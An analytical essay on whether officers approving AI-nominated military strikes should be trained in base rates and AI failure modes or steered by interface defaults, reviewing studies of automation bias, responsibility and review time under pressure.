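Another difficulty is that soldiers can't refuse training, whereas the definition Herzog and Hertwig use says people "can decline to engage with" a boost. Volunteers chose to join, but philosophers disagree about how much this helps. Some hold that a person under tight outside constraint isn't autonomous, even if she accepted it freely. Critics reply that this would deny autonomy to people merely for choosing a way of life that a theorist dislikes, but that reply doesn't apply to conscripts, who didn't choose to serve.

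Arvanitis and Kalliris draw a more useful distinction between people who follow a rule to avoid punishment or guilt and people who follow it because they accept its purpose and find that it fits their wider values. In the psychological theory they use, only the second counts as self-government. After a compulsory course, an officer could follow the rule for either reason. She is more likely to accept it as her own if instructors explain it and let her challenge it. An inspector can ask whether she would keep using it if nobody were checking.

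In *Only giving orders* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), volunteers took turns as a commander, an agent and a victim who received painful shocks. Agents had a weaker sense of agency (the experience of causing one's own actions and their effects) when a commander forced them to give a shock than when they chose freely. Giving orders also weakened the commanders' sense of agency. If orders have the same effect in targeting, an approver and her headquarters might each feel that the other had decided on the strike.

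A right to depart from the rule may not be enough to prevent this. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025), officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when they did so for someone else's benefit. The researchers suggest that the cadets did not take "full authorship" of disobeying. Approvers may therefore need to practise overruling the rule during training. But both studies used indirect measures of how people experience an action, and an officer may feel detached from a decision that she understands and can justify.

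The most serious objection is that an instructor shapes approvers' choices, just as a screen designer does, by deciding which signs they learn to look for. For example, an instructor might teach them to look for long tubes and ignore where a vehicle spent the morning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that someone whose education has left her unable to question her own attitudes is governed by her "programmers".

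This is worse when the approver and the software share a blind spot. Anna Greipl, writing for the Lieber Institute, describes software that looks for threats in how people walk or behave. It may mistake a civilian with a disability for a threat because its training data left out people who move as he does. Users who share the assumptions built into the software are unlikely to notice the mistake. The same could happen with vehicles if one group of officers chose both the software's training pictures and the examples for the course. An approver would then confirm the software's errors while believing she had checked its recommendations independently.

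Counting gives approvers some defence against this. If an instructor says that a long tube marks a launcher, an approver trained to count can ask how many of last month's misidentified lorries also had one. A drilled approver has only the sign to go on. Both were trained, but only the first can use her training to correct the instructor, which supports Sims and Müller's doubts about the label "boost".

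### When a nudge offers a reason

Nudges may also support authorship better than their critics think. Levy rejects the critics' claim that nudges bypass people's reasoning. Many defenders accept that claim and reply that people's surroundings will bypass their reasoning anyway, but Levy, like Gigerenzer's camp, thinks people usually read a default, or a place at the top of a list, as a recommendation. He adds that it is often rational to follow one.

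One of Levy's examples concerns lung specialists who read about a patient. When the choice was entirely theirs, 54% ordered a scan, but 71% let a scan go ahead when they learned that an emergency doctor had already ordered it. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, because in their view only clinical information should count. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is also evidence. He similarly argues that people who are tired or busy have good reason to give more weight to advice, because they are temporarily less able to judge.

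Levy doesn't defend every nudge. A bad default gives people a bad reason, and he compares this to lying to them. His argument therefore covers some targeting nudges better than others:

- Showing the evidence against a nomination first is the clearest case. Levy calls devices like this "nudges to reason" in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, because they change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence.
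- A symbol that fades as the aid becomes less reliable also qualifies, since it gives the approver relevant information.
- A "hold" default is a sound recommendation where most flags are false, provided the approver knows that it applies to every row. If she thinks that staff have found something wrong with this particular vehicle, it misleads her.
- An "approve" default on vehicles that nobody has checked is a false recommendation.
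- A ten-second pause gives her no reason either way, only time to find one.

The comparison with doctors is also limited because the specialists learned what a second person had decided, whereas a targeting aid might set the default from its own score. An approver who considered both the score and the default would then count the same evidence twice. That is another reason to publish who or what set the default.

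Levy also allows that people can respond to a reason without being aware of it. That may make their response rational, but it doesn't give them full authorship of it. An approver who doesn't know why she withheld approval can't explain the decision to an inspector or notice when the reason no longer applies.

The philosopher Geoff Keeling has denied that nudges to reason respect autonomy. Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, replies that Keeling shows at most that they may threaten autonomy when people use them in certain ways and circumstances. Such circumstances could easily arise in targeting. A headquarters that switches its default for an offensive could also move the contrary evidence to the end. The approver would then be following someone else's plan even though everything on the screen was true.

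### If the nudged approver makes fewer mistakes

Suppose a trial compares two units that stop the same number of launchers. For every 1,000 nominations, the nudged unit wrongly strikes 4 lorries and the boosted unit wrongly strikes 7. Boosting would leave the decisions more fully with the approvers, but three more drivers would die, and nobody could justify that to the drivers' families by saying the approvers had decided more for themselves.

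Raz's view supports the nudge here. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* reports that he held autonomy to be valuable only in pursuit of the good, and calls that claim too strong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise treat control as necessary but not sufficient for a good outcome. In one of their examples, a commander deliberately carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that can't comply with the law of war, and she is guilty because she is fully in control.

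It is still valuable for the approver to make the decision herself. A dead driver's family then has someone who can explain what happened, and the approver doesn't have to answer for a decision she didn't really make. The force also benefits, because an officer who knows why she was wrong can help prevent the next mistake.

It may also save lives when conditions change. Suppose that after the enemy introduces decoys, the nudged unit wrongly strikes 30 lorries per 1,000 nominations and the boosted unit 12, because trained approvers notice that something is different. If p is the share of nominations made under such unfamiliar conditions, the two designs do equally well when

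4(1 − p) + 30p = 7(1 − p) + 12p

This gives p = 1/7, or about 14%. Fewer drivers are killed with the nudge if p is lower than this, and with the boost if it is higher. The real figures could favour either design, but a trial held only in familiar conditions would miss the main practical benefit claimed for authorship.

If designs were judged only by the number of mistakes, a force would have no reason to keep an approver once the software became accurate enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven resist this conclusion because they hold that a system that fails to track human reasons is not under meaningful human control, however efficient it is. A force could accept their view without trying to maximise the approver's authorship of the decision. It could require that, for every strike, the approver understand the recommendation and be able to give reasons for acting on it. Among designs that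 met this minimum, it would choose whichever led to less wrongful harm.

Under such a minimum, the people of a town might die because the force refused to use an "approve" default, which might catch launchers that thoughtful approvers miss. A "hold" default creates much less conflict. It prevents some strikes but never carries one out, so a force can keep it and still require the approver to have her own reasons for every vehicle she approves.

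### Who takes the blame

Training also makes an approver easier to blame. If an untrained officer reads a score of 94 as 94% certainty and approves a lorry, people will ask why the force let her approve targets. If she has taken a course in base rates, the force can say that she knew better. But she still has no control over how many vehicles arrive, how much time she gets, or whether the tally is accurate.

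Bovens raises a general version of this worry, citing the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein. They argue that measures aimed at individuals tend to crowd out changes to the system, because politicians and business leaders like to push responsibility onto individuals. A campaign for longer family meals, for example, may distract from the lack of decent food shops in poor areas.

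Nudging is open to the same charge. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015), Gerd Gigerenzer objects to justifying nudges on the grounds that people lack rationality, because this blames the individual mind for social problems and ignores the institutions that profit from steering people. A headquarters could similarly blame the approver by pointing out that the default was "hold" and the approver chose to change it.

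Hertwig and colleagues reply that boosting is one tool among many and doesn't replace measures such as seatbelt laws and tobacco taxes. That is a fair defence of the theory, but a headquarters could still run a cheap course and change nothing else.

Tracing gives the approver better protection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots, who rely on automatic systems to avoid collisions. Before flying, a pilot should check that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency, and its designers should make that check possible. If he makes the check and the system still fails through no fault of his own, responsibility passes to the people who designed, built or maintained it.

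An approver could make a similar check at the start of each shift by asking for the current false-alarm rate, finding out whether a second source is available, and confirming that she may hold vehicles without penalty. If the answers are bad, she must be able to refuse the list. Without that power, training only helps her see a danger she can't prevent. Her position would then resemble Jim's in a well-known philosophical example, in which a captain tells him to choose one prisoner to be shot and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility back to the captain, who set up the choice.

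Boosting can still help close a gap in responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' concern, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Training would supply the missing knowledge, but it would be unfair to train only the most junior person.

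Greipl similarly regards control as spread over a system's whole life, from the decision to invest in it to the review after its use. She writes that time limits and steps that force people to engage with the output may reduce the risks but are unlikely to be enough. She sees much of AI's potential in building people's decision-making skills at levels well above the tactical. A course in base rates could therefore begin with the officers who set the threshold and the pace. Once they have worked out for themselves that 495 of 585 flags are false, they can't later claim that they didn't know what they were asking of an approver with thirty seconds per vehicle.

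## Whether trained approvers reject wrong recommendations

A course in base rates helps only if officers who have taken it reject bad nominations and still accept good ones. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people who approve real targets to take such a course. The closest military evidence comes from comparing cadets with civilians of about the same age, and civilian trials have tested short lessons on the mistakes AI makes.

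### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and taken the same test in a nine-country survey in 2022. Everyone started with five untimed practice rounds with feedback, followed by ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. In most of these ten rounds, participants then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

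The main comparison covers rounds with AI advice in the easier half of the test, where the picture showed enough to determine the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. By the researchers' measure, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. Cadets therefore showed less automation bias but about as much algorithm aversion, although Kahn and colleagues had expected them to show less of both.

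The rates for following wrong advice look low partly because the AI was right in about half the rounds, and nobody could make this error in those rounds. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for other differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets made only 20 of these errors, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Their odds of making one could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to four-fifths of the public's.

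### What counts as rejecting advice

The 44.4% is harder to interpret because it seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. Each cadet had five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, which gives about 524 rounds with advice across all cadets. The published total is 516, which is so close that it must include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start.

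The advice would have been correct in about 258 of those rounds, and cadets kept their first answer in 229 of them. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, they already agreed with the advice in about 199 of the 229. They would then have refused a correction in 30 of the 59 rounds where their first answer was wrong, or 51%. The same calculation for the public, who were right 52% of the time during practice, gives 304 refusals in 382 rounds, or 80%. But if both groups' first answers were right 65% of the time once the clock was running, cadets would have refused 68% of corrections and the public 72%. Cadets may have been about as reluctant as the public to accept a correction, or much less so.

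*Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of how to combine human and machine judgements, avoids this problem by counting acceptance only where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

An approver's situation also differs from the cadets' in ways that affect both errors. Participants had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, which served as a check, whereas many targeting aids show the score first. The AI was no more accurate than a coin toss, so someone who ignored it would have done no worse on average. Ignoring a real aid that was right far more often would mean rejecting many correct recommendations. The test also didn't cover errors of omission, such as missing an aircraft that the software never flagged.

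### Why the gap may not come from training

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training makes appropriate use of AI more likely, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. West Point chooses its students, so they weren't assigned to the training at random. Of the 529 cadets whom the course director emailed, 236 completed the survey, in return for a small bonus in their course marks. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The cadets were also surveyed three years later, so they had had more time to get used to AI tools.

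The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing on a test with two possible answers. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to almost any adviser, so part of the gap may reflect weaker identification skills rather than too much trust in machines.

The researchers adjusted for practice scores and for an index of AI background that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. Cadets scored 0.41 on the index, compared with 0.25 for the public. Neither practice scores nor the index predicted who would follow wrong advice, and the difference between cadets and the public remained after the adjustment. This counts against the simple explanation that knowing more about AI protected the cadets.

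It doesn't rule out skill at the task, because five practice rounds measure skill poorly. A cadet who could identify 77% of aircraft in the long run would get three or fewer of the five right about one time in three. Adjusting for such a rough score removes only part of the difference in skill. The AI index has a similar weakness, since its knowledge component consisted of two quiz questions.

Cadets also responded to how the survey described the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was said to have "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6% when it was said to be still in training. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a strength, and it would usually be sensible outside the experiment, but here the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. A supplier's assurance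 could sway trained officers in the same way.

### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), in which 9,000 adults took the aircraft test. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding.

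The study compared people whose AI knowledge already differed, so it doesn't show that knowledge causes this pattern. If knowledge does cause it, an afternoon's course could turn a wary officer who knows little about AI into an overconfident one. The study also counted every change of answer, including corrections, and it has little data at the upper end of the curve because only 25 people answered both AI knowledge questions fully correctly.

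More AI background seemed to help participants who had done badly in practice make better changes to their answers. The share of their changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Participants who were better at the task switched less often. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25% of the time.

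### Teaching people how AI fails

Randomised trials can separate the effect of a lesson from differences between people who seek one out and those who don't. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Half read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, and the others read only a general introduction. All then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles, four of which were wrong.

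Pupils who had read the longer text adopted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few pupils, the text could have reduced the adoption of wrong answers by as much as 27 percentage points or increased it by as much as 13. Those who had read it also ignored 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. In this test, pupils who declined ChatGPT's answer could no longer choose it, so anyone who wanted to work out the puzzle alone was bound to get it wrong if ChatGPT had been right.

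Puppart and Aru cite older trials with more encouraging results. In Chiang and Yin (2021), a short warning that an AI does worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In Morrill and Noetel (2023), a five-minute text reduced both errors.

Longer teaching worked better in a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop in which pupils practised judging and revising the questions they put to a chatbot. Two days later, 116 pupils, 76 of whom had attended the workshop, solved science problems with a chatbot's help. For each problem, they could use a suggested question that was either well written or missing important information.

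| | With the lesson | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian pupils: adopted a wrong answer | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Estonian pupils: ignored a right answer | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| French pupils: accepted a poor question | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| French pupils: declined a good question | 25.6% | 20.8% |

The French pupils rejected more poor questions and did not clearly reject more good ones. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct, which is closer to an approver's job. However, the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable and left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The better results may partly reflect which pupils took part.

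People can still be misled by wrong recommendations after longer training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme, according to NEJM Clinician. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions were either error-free or contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted. Doctors who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. Since all the doctors had taken the programme, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

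Simply urging people to be suspicious may be worse than teaching them nothing. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from Paderborn University, describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with an AI whose advice got worse over time. Telling participants to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to lower it.

Whether general suspicion helps depends on the base rate of launchers among flagged vehicles. Suppose, for illustration, that a lesson changed approvers' errors as much as the Estonian text changed the pupils'. In farm country, where 495 of the 585 flagged vehicles are harmless, approvers would wrongly approve about 36 fewer harmless vehicles but wrongly reject about 16 more launchers. After the rocket brigade moves in, with 1,800 launchers and 400 other vehicles flagged, they would wrongly approve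 about 29 fewer harmless vehicles but wrongly reject about 319 more launchers. A force should want approvers who can tell good nominations from bad ones, because approvers who are merely harder to persuade could reject enough launchers to leave a town exposed.

### Skill at the job itself

Medical studies suggest that experience in a task helps people resist bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, even the very experienced rated only 45.5% correctly, compared with 24.8% for the moderately experienced and 19.8% for the inexperienced.

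Skilled people may also reject advice that would correct their mistakes. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) analyses an art task done by non-experts and a professional task in dermatology. Misleading advice cut accuracy by 17 percentage points in art but only 7 in dermatology. People who started with the right answer kept it when the AI was wrong 67% of the time in art and 85% in dermatology. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they accepted the correction 31% of the time in art but only 10% in dermatology. The tasks differ too much to attribute these gaps to expertise alone.

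In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), professional tutors also seem to have made mistakes more often than lay people when the AI was right (20.6% versus 13.4%). The difference was no longer significant when the AI explained its reasoning in words. If approvers behave similarly, experienced officers may need reasons they can check more than further warnings about machines.

Experience with AI is less closely linked to good judgement. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had used AI before accepted 47.1% of the AI's corrections, compared with 51.0% for people who hadn't.

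### What senior officers say they trust

The officers who approve strikes are often much more senior than cadets. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each read nine descriptions of a military AI system in an imagined war. Features such as the system's precision, its independence and the resulting civilian deaths varied at random. The officers then rated their trust in the system, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

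Officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 in the scenarios with the most deaths. International regulation raised trust compared with no regulation, but whether allies or adversaries also used the technology made no clear difference.

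Lushenko concludes that officers don't defer to machines uncritically. The officers' survey answers suggest that they care about the right things, but they were rating systems whose results they already knew. An approver has to decide before knowing whether civilians will die. An officer who distrusts autonomous weapons in a survey might still approve a civilian vehicle as a target at three in the morning.

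Because the officers care about precision, it also matters what they think the word means. One wanted "above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems that had no human to hold accountable, but an officer can learn little from such a figure without knowing how common real targets were in the test.

### Proposals and how far anyone has tested them

Governments have largely chosen training as a remedy. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for personnel to understand what their systems can and can't do, partly to reduce automation bias. The US Defense Department's 2020 AI education strategy divides learners into six groups, from people who lead AI work to those who only use the results. Other proposals would have decision-makers play through crises in which an AI misleads them, or read specially written fiction about such failures.

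One institutional proposal is to give a staff member the job of challenging each machine recommendation, so that the approver isn't alone in disagreeing with the software and her colleagues. Kahn and colleagues add that standing procedures can cause the same errors as automation bias if they require staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

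Feedback is better supported by evidence than most of these ideas. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on repeated conversations with an adviser. People adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice only when the researchers told them which answers had been right. Without this feedback, an AI that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. An approver who never learns what she hit is in the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

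| Proposal | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teach users how AI fails | Lessons for pupils, by Puppart and Aru and Clerc and colleagues | Mixed, and one lesson made pupils ignore more right answers |
| Urge users to be sceptical | Image classification, described by Paderborn University | No gain, and performance tended to fall |
| Tell users how reliable the aid is | Simulated rifle-mounted aids, for the Canadian defence department | More appropriate reliance |
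| Tell users which answers were right | Repeated advice, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* | Reliance followed the quality of the advice |
| Use role-play or fiction about AI failures | Apparently none that counts both errors | Unknown |
| Appoint someone to challenge the software | Apparently none in targeting | Unknown |

Researchers could test the last two fairly cheaply with recorded cases. They would assign officers or whole teams at random, include both correctly flagged vehicles and false alarms, and count wrong approvals and wrong rejections. If they used only false alarms, a course could look successful even if it had only taught people to reject more recommendations.

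### Which explanation fits best

Competence with AI is the weakest of the three explanations for the cadets' results. It didn't predict their errors, and lessons tested in randomised trials elsewhere have had mixed effects. The improvement among weaker participants in the nine-country study suggests that it may still help people choose which advice to accept.

The West Point figures fit military selection only in that being a cadet still mattered after the adjustments. But that remaining difference could reflect admission standards, military training, nationality, the year of the survey and how hard people tried. The study can't separate these, so calling the difference "selection" does little to explain it.

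Skill at the task has the broadest support. The cadets were much better at identifying aircraft before they received any advice, the more accurate participants in the nine-country survey changed their answers less, and the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions. These studies don't prove that skill made the difference, because none of them randomised it. They do suggest that a force with only a few hours for training should spend most of them having approvers identify real launchers and lorries in pictures, showing them the right answer after each one, and should include cases where the software was right and the approver's first answer was wrong.

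## What boosting costs when time is short

An approver who has learned to judge nominations still needs time to judge each one. Boosting requires hours of training beforehand, extra seconds for each nomination, and further training when skills fade or the software changes. A force can schedule the training for a quiet week at a base, but approvers need the extra seconds when a launcher may be about to fire and there is far less time to spare.

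### Seconds at the screen

Suppose three approvers share 60 nominations an hour, which gives them 180 seconds for each. An ordinary review takes 150 seconds. The force then adds a 60-second check, in which the approver works out the odds from the unit's tally and looks for an innocent explanation. With these invented figures, the three can handle:

| Nominations that get the check | Average review time | Capacity per hour |
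|---|---|---|
| None | 150 seconds | 72 |
| One in five | 162 seconds | About 67 |
| Half | 180 seconds | 60 |
| All | 210 seconds | About 51 |

If every nomination gets the check, the backlog grows by nearly nine an hour, leaving about 69 vehicles waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift. The approvers can keep up if they check one in five, but they are then busy 90% of the time and have little slack when several nominations arrive together. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average wait before anyone opens a nomination rises from about three and a half minutes with no checks to more than seven. A launcher can fire and leave in that time, so urgent cases would have to jump the queue.

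*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output in fields where errors are costly, states the general limit as V × L ≤ C. V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' total time. Training and hiring can raise C, but not as fast as software can raise V. At 300 nominations an hour, each of the three approvers has 36 seconds per nomination, too little for either the ordinary review or the longer one. The force would need 13 approvers for the ordinary review and 18 for the longer one.

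A headquarters may not notice when reviews become too hurried. In farm country, about 51 of 60 nominations an hour are false, and approvers who catch 95% of the false ones approve the other two or three. At 300 nominations an hour, about 255 are false, and if haste lowers the catch rate to 90%, approvers let about 25 through. But they also catch more false nominations, about 230 an hour instead of 48, and a headquarters that counts only those could conclude that its approvers have become more vigilant.

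Training might offset some of the time the check takes. If practised approvers needed only 120 seconds for an ordinary review, they could add the check to every nomination and still handle 60 an hour. But there is little evidence that training speeds up reviews. In the British Army trial, officers who had learned a simple rule reported less mental demand but not detectably less time pressure.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) sets a stricter rule for AI in software development. If a competent reviewer would need more time than is available, the action should not go into a queue for human approval, and the machine should act alone within preset limits. That may suit software, but in targeting it would remove the human approver. A force that wants to keep human approval has to slow the nominations, add approvers, or leave on hold any nominations they can't review.

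### How people use advice in a hurry

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured how much a forced check hinders people who have to hurry. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicine for sick aliens. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but workable one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with a timer that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle. The best answer scored 1 and the workable one 0.5.

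| | Seconds per puzzle | Average score | Matched the AI when its advice was flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, advice shown at once | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| No timer, own answer first | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| Timer, advice shown at once | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Timer, own answer first | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |
| Timer, no AI | 44 | 0.51 | – |

Answering first added 3 seconds per puzzle without the timer and 14 with it. Over 100 timed puzzles, people would take about 23 minutes longer and follow about six fewer flawed recommendations, or roughly four minutes for each one avoided. A force with four minutes to spare would surely use them to prevent a wrong strike. But the average scores of the two timed groups with AI did not differ detectably, so the extra time reduced overreliance without clearly improving the answers.

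In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the same team switched the timer on and off every five minutes. Once people had worked with the timer on, they kept up much the same pace after it went off. If approvers do this too, a unit may keep rushing for some time after a busy week.

Newer studies have tested tasks closer to examining a drone image. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. The participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, then saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their own answers in 17.7% of cases after two seconds and 14.8% after ten. With the system's help, their accuracy was 77.6% after two seconds and 79.8% after ten, so having less time lowered it only slightly.

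The system alone would have outperformed the people using it at every speed, which is a problem for anyone who wants a person to make the final decision. If a targeting aid were equally reliable in the field, overrides by hurried approvers might cause harm more often than they prevented it. But few forces can assume such reliability where launchers are rare.

Doctors also rely on AI more when they are short of time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. Half the images had a time limit. Reliance rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with one, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer). Experts with more professional experience relied on it less.

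Neither study found a clear increase in how often people accepted wrong advice under time pressure, but the pathologists' resulting errors were larger. Hua and colleagues included only two system errors at each viewing time, too few to rule out an effect. In those cases, accuracy fell by 31% after people saw the system's verdict if they had viewed the faces for ten seconds, and by 44% if they had viewed them for two.

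A delay doesn't have to be long to be useful. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reviews studies in which well-explained delays helped people tell good advice from bad. Readers skimmed when there was too little friction and found it a burden when there was too much. None of this research establishes how many seconds an approver needs, so a force would have to time its own approvers on recorded cases.

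### Choosing which cases to check

If only one nomination in five can get the extra minute, someone has to choose which. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) offers a rule for software that reads financial documents. Let q be the chance that an answer is already right, L the harm from an error, c the cost of a review, and r the chance of an error remaining after it. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − q)L, and reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is therefore worthwhile when

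q < 1 − r − c/L

An approver might apply this to a vehicle that she is 90% sure is a launcher, when a check would leave a 4% chance of error. If the force regards a wrong strike as 50 times as bad as a minute's delay, c/L is 0.02, and the check is worthwhile whenever q is below 94%. Her 90% is below that limit, so she should check. If a crew is raising a launch tube, a minute's delay might be a tenth as bad as a wrong strike. The limit then falls to 86%, which is below her 90%, so she should decide at once.

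The approver's skill also affects the result. If a poorly trained approver would still be wrong 12% of the time after the check, the check wouldn't help when the machine is right 90% of the time, even if it took no time. A force that adds checks without training people to do them may lose time without reducing errors.

Another approach is to sort cases by the machine's confidence. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), software accepts the cases it is confident about, rejects the clear negatives, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to people. A targeting force could still have a person approve every strike and use the same method to decide which cases get the extra minute. But in the unit's tally, 24 of the 60 flagged vehicles that scored 90 or more were not launchers, and a check reserved for middling scores would miss all of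 them.

*Careful Judge* (2026) deals with this by also sending people a random selection of cases in which the AI is confident, and using their answers to correct it. Random checks are better at exposing a repeated mistake than at stopping each instance of it. If one high-scoring vehicle in five got the check, about 19 of the 24 would still go without it. But if all 24 were lorries carrying steel pipes, the chance that none of them got the check would be less than 1%, and an approver who recognised the pipes could then warn her colleagues about the rest.

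Letting approvers decide when to take the extra minute is unreliable because people are poor judges of when they need it. In the face-matching study, first answers that people called "definitely" right were right only 73.9% of the time. A check triggered by the answer "guess" would have covered 26% of the cases and 32% of the wrong first answers, only slightly better than checking the same number of cases at random.

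Machine advice also makes people less willing to admit doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 863 people in which advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers by about 30 percentage points. Raising the stakes did not clearly change that drop. Approvers should therefore record their doubts before they see the score.

Even a doubtful case may be a poor use of a reviewer's limited time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) examines which wrong answers go uninspected when the review budget is fixed. A shape under a tarpaulin may be the most uncertain vehicle on the list, but if no second sensor is available, another minute of review won't make it less uncertain. The reviewer would do more good by checking another vehicle's unread radar result.

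*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a quicker device, a yellow flag on predictions about which the software is uncertain. The flag takes almost no time to read. But the proposal depends on the software's uncertainty estimates being accurate, and approvers could mistake a missing flag for an all-clear.

The force could also decide which approvers must answer before seeing the machine's advice. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who often followed flawed advice in the first half of a session tended to do the same in the second. On hard puzzles under time pressure, making these people answer first raised their scores from 55% to 70%. Others scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the advice at once. This analysis was exploratory, but a force could use recorded vehicles to find out which approvers need to answer first.

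Mixing the designs may make people less careful when they see the AI's advice immediately. Without a timer, people who saw the advice immediately on only some puzzles followed flawed advice on those puzzles more often than people who saw it immediately on every puzzle. Checking one nomination in five might similarly make approvers less careful with the other four. However, Swaroop and colleagues did not find this effect under time pressure.

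### Training after the *Vincennes*

Training lets people do some of their thinking before they are short of time, and the US Navy has studied this at length. A course in distrusting machines would not have helped the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who overrode their combat system in 1988 and killed 290 people aboard an airliner. The year before, the commander of another American warship, the USS *Stark*, held fire on an approaching aircraft he did not consider a threat, and it attacked and killed members of his crew.

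The two incidents led to a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), as McCarthy, Johnston and Paris explain in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*. The Navy needed to improve officers' judgement, because training that only made them more ready to fire would have prevented one disaster and made the other more likely.

Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, based one part of the programme on nine incidents in which officers had to decide whether to attack a contact of unknown intent. Experienced officers recognise most situations quickly, but they also test the story they have formed. The training teaches officers to look for three kinds of weakness in it:

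- The evidence may be incomplete. An aircraft's speed and height may show that it is military without showing whether it is hostile.
- The evidence may conflict. A course towards the ship suggests an attack, while a slow speed suggests a routine patrol.
- The story may rest on a doubtful assumption. A turn towards the ship looks hostile until someone realises that the pilot may be too far away to have detected the ship.

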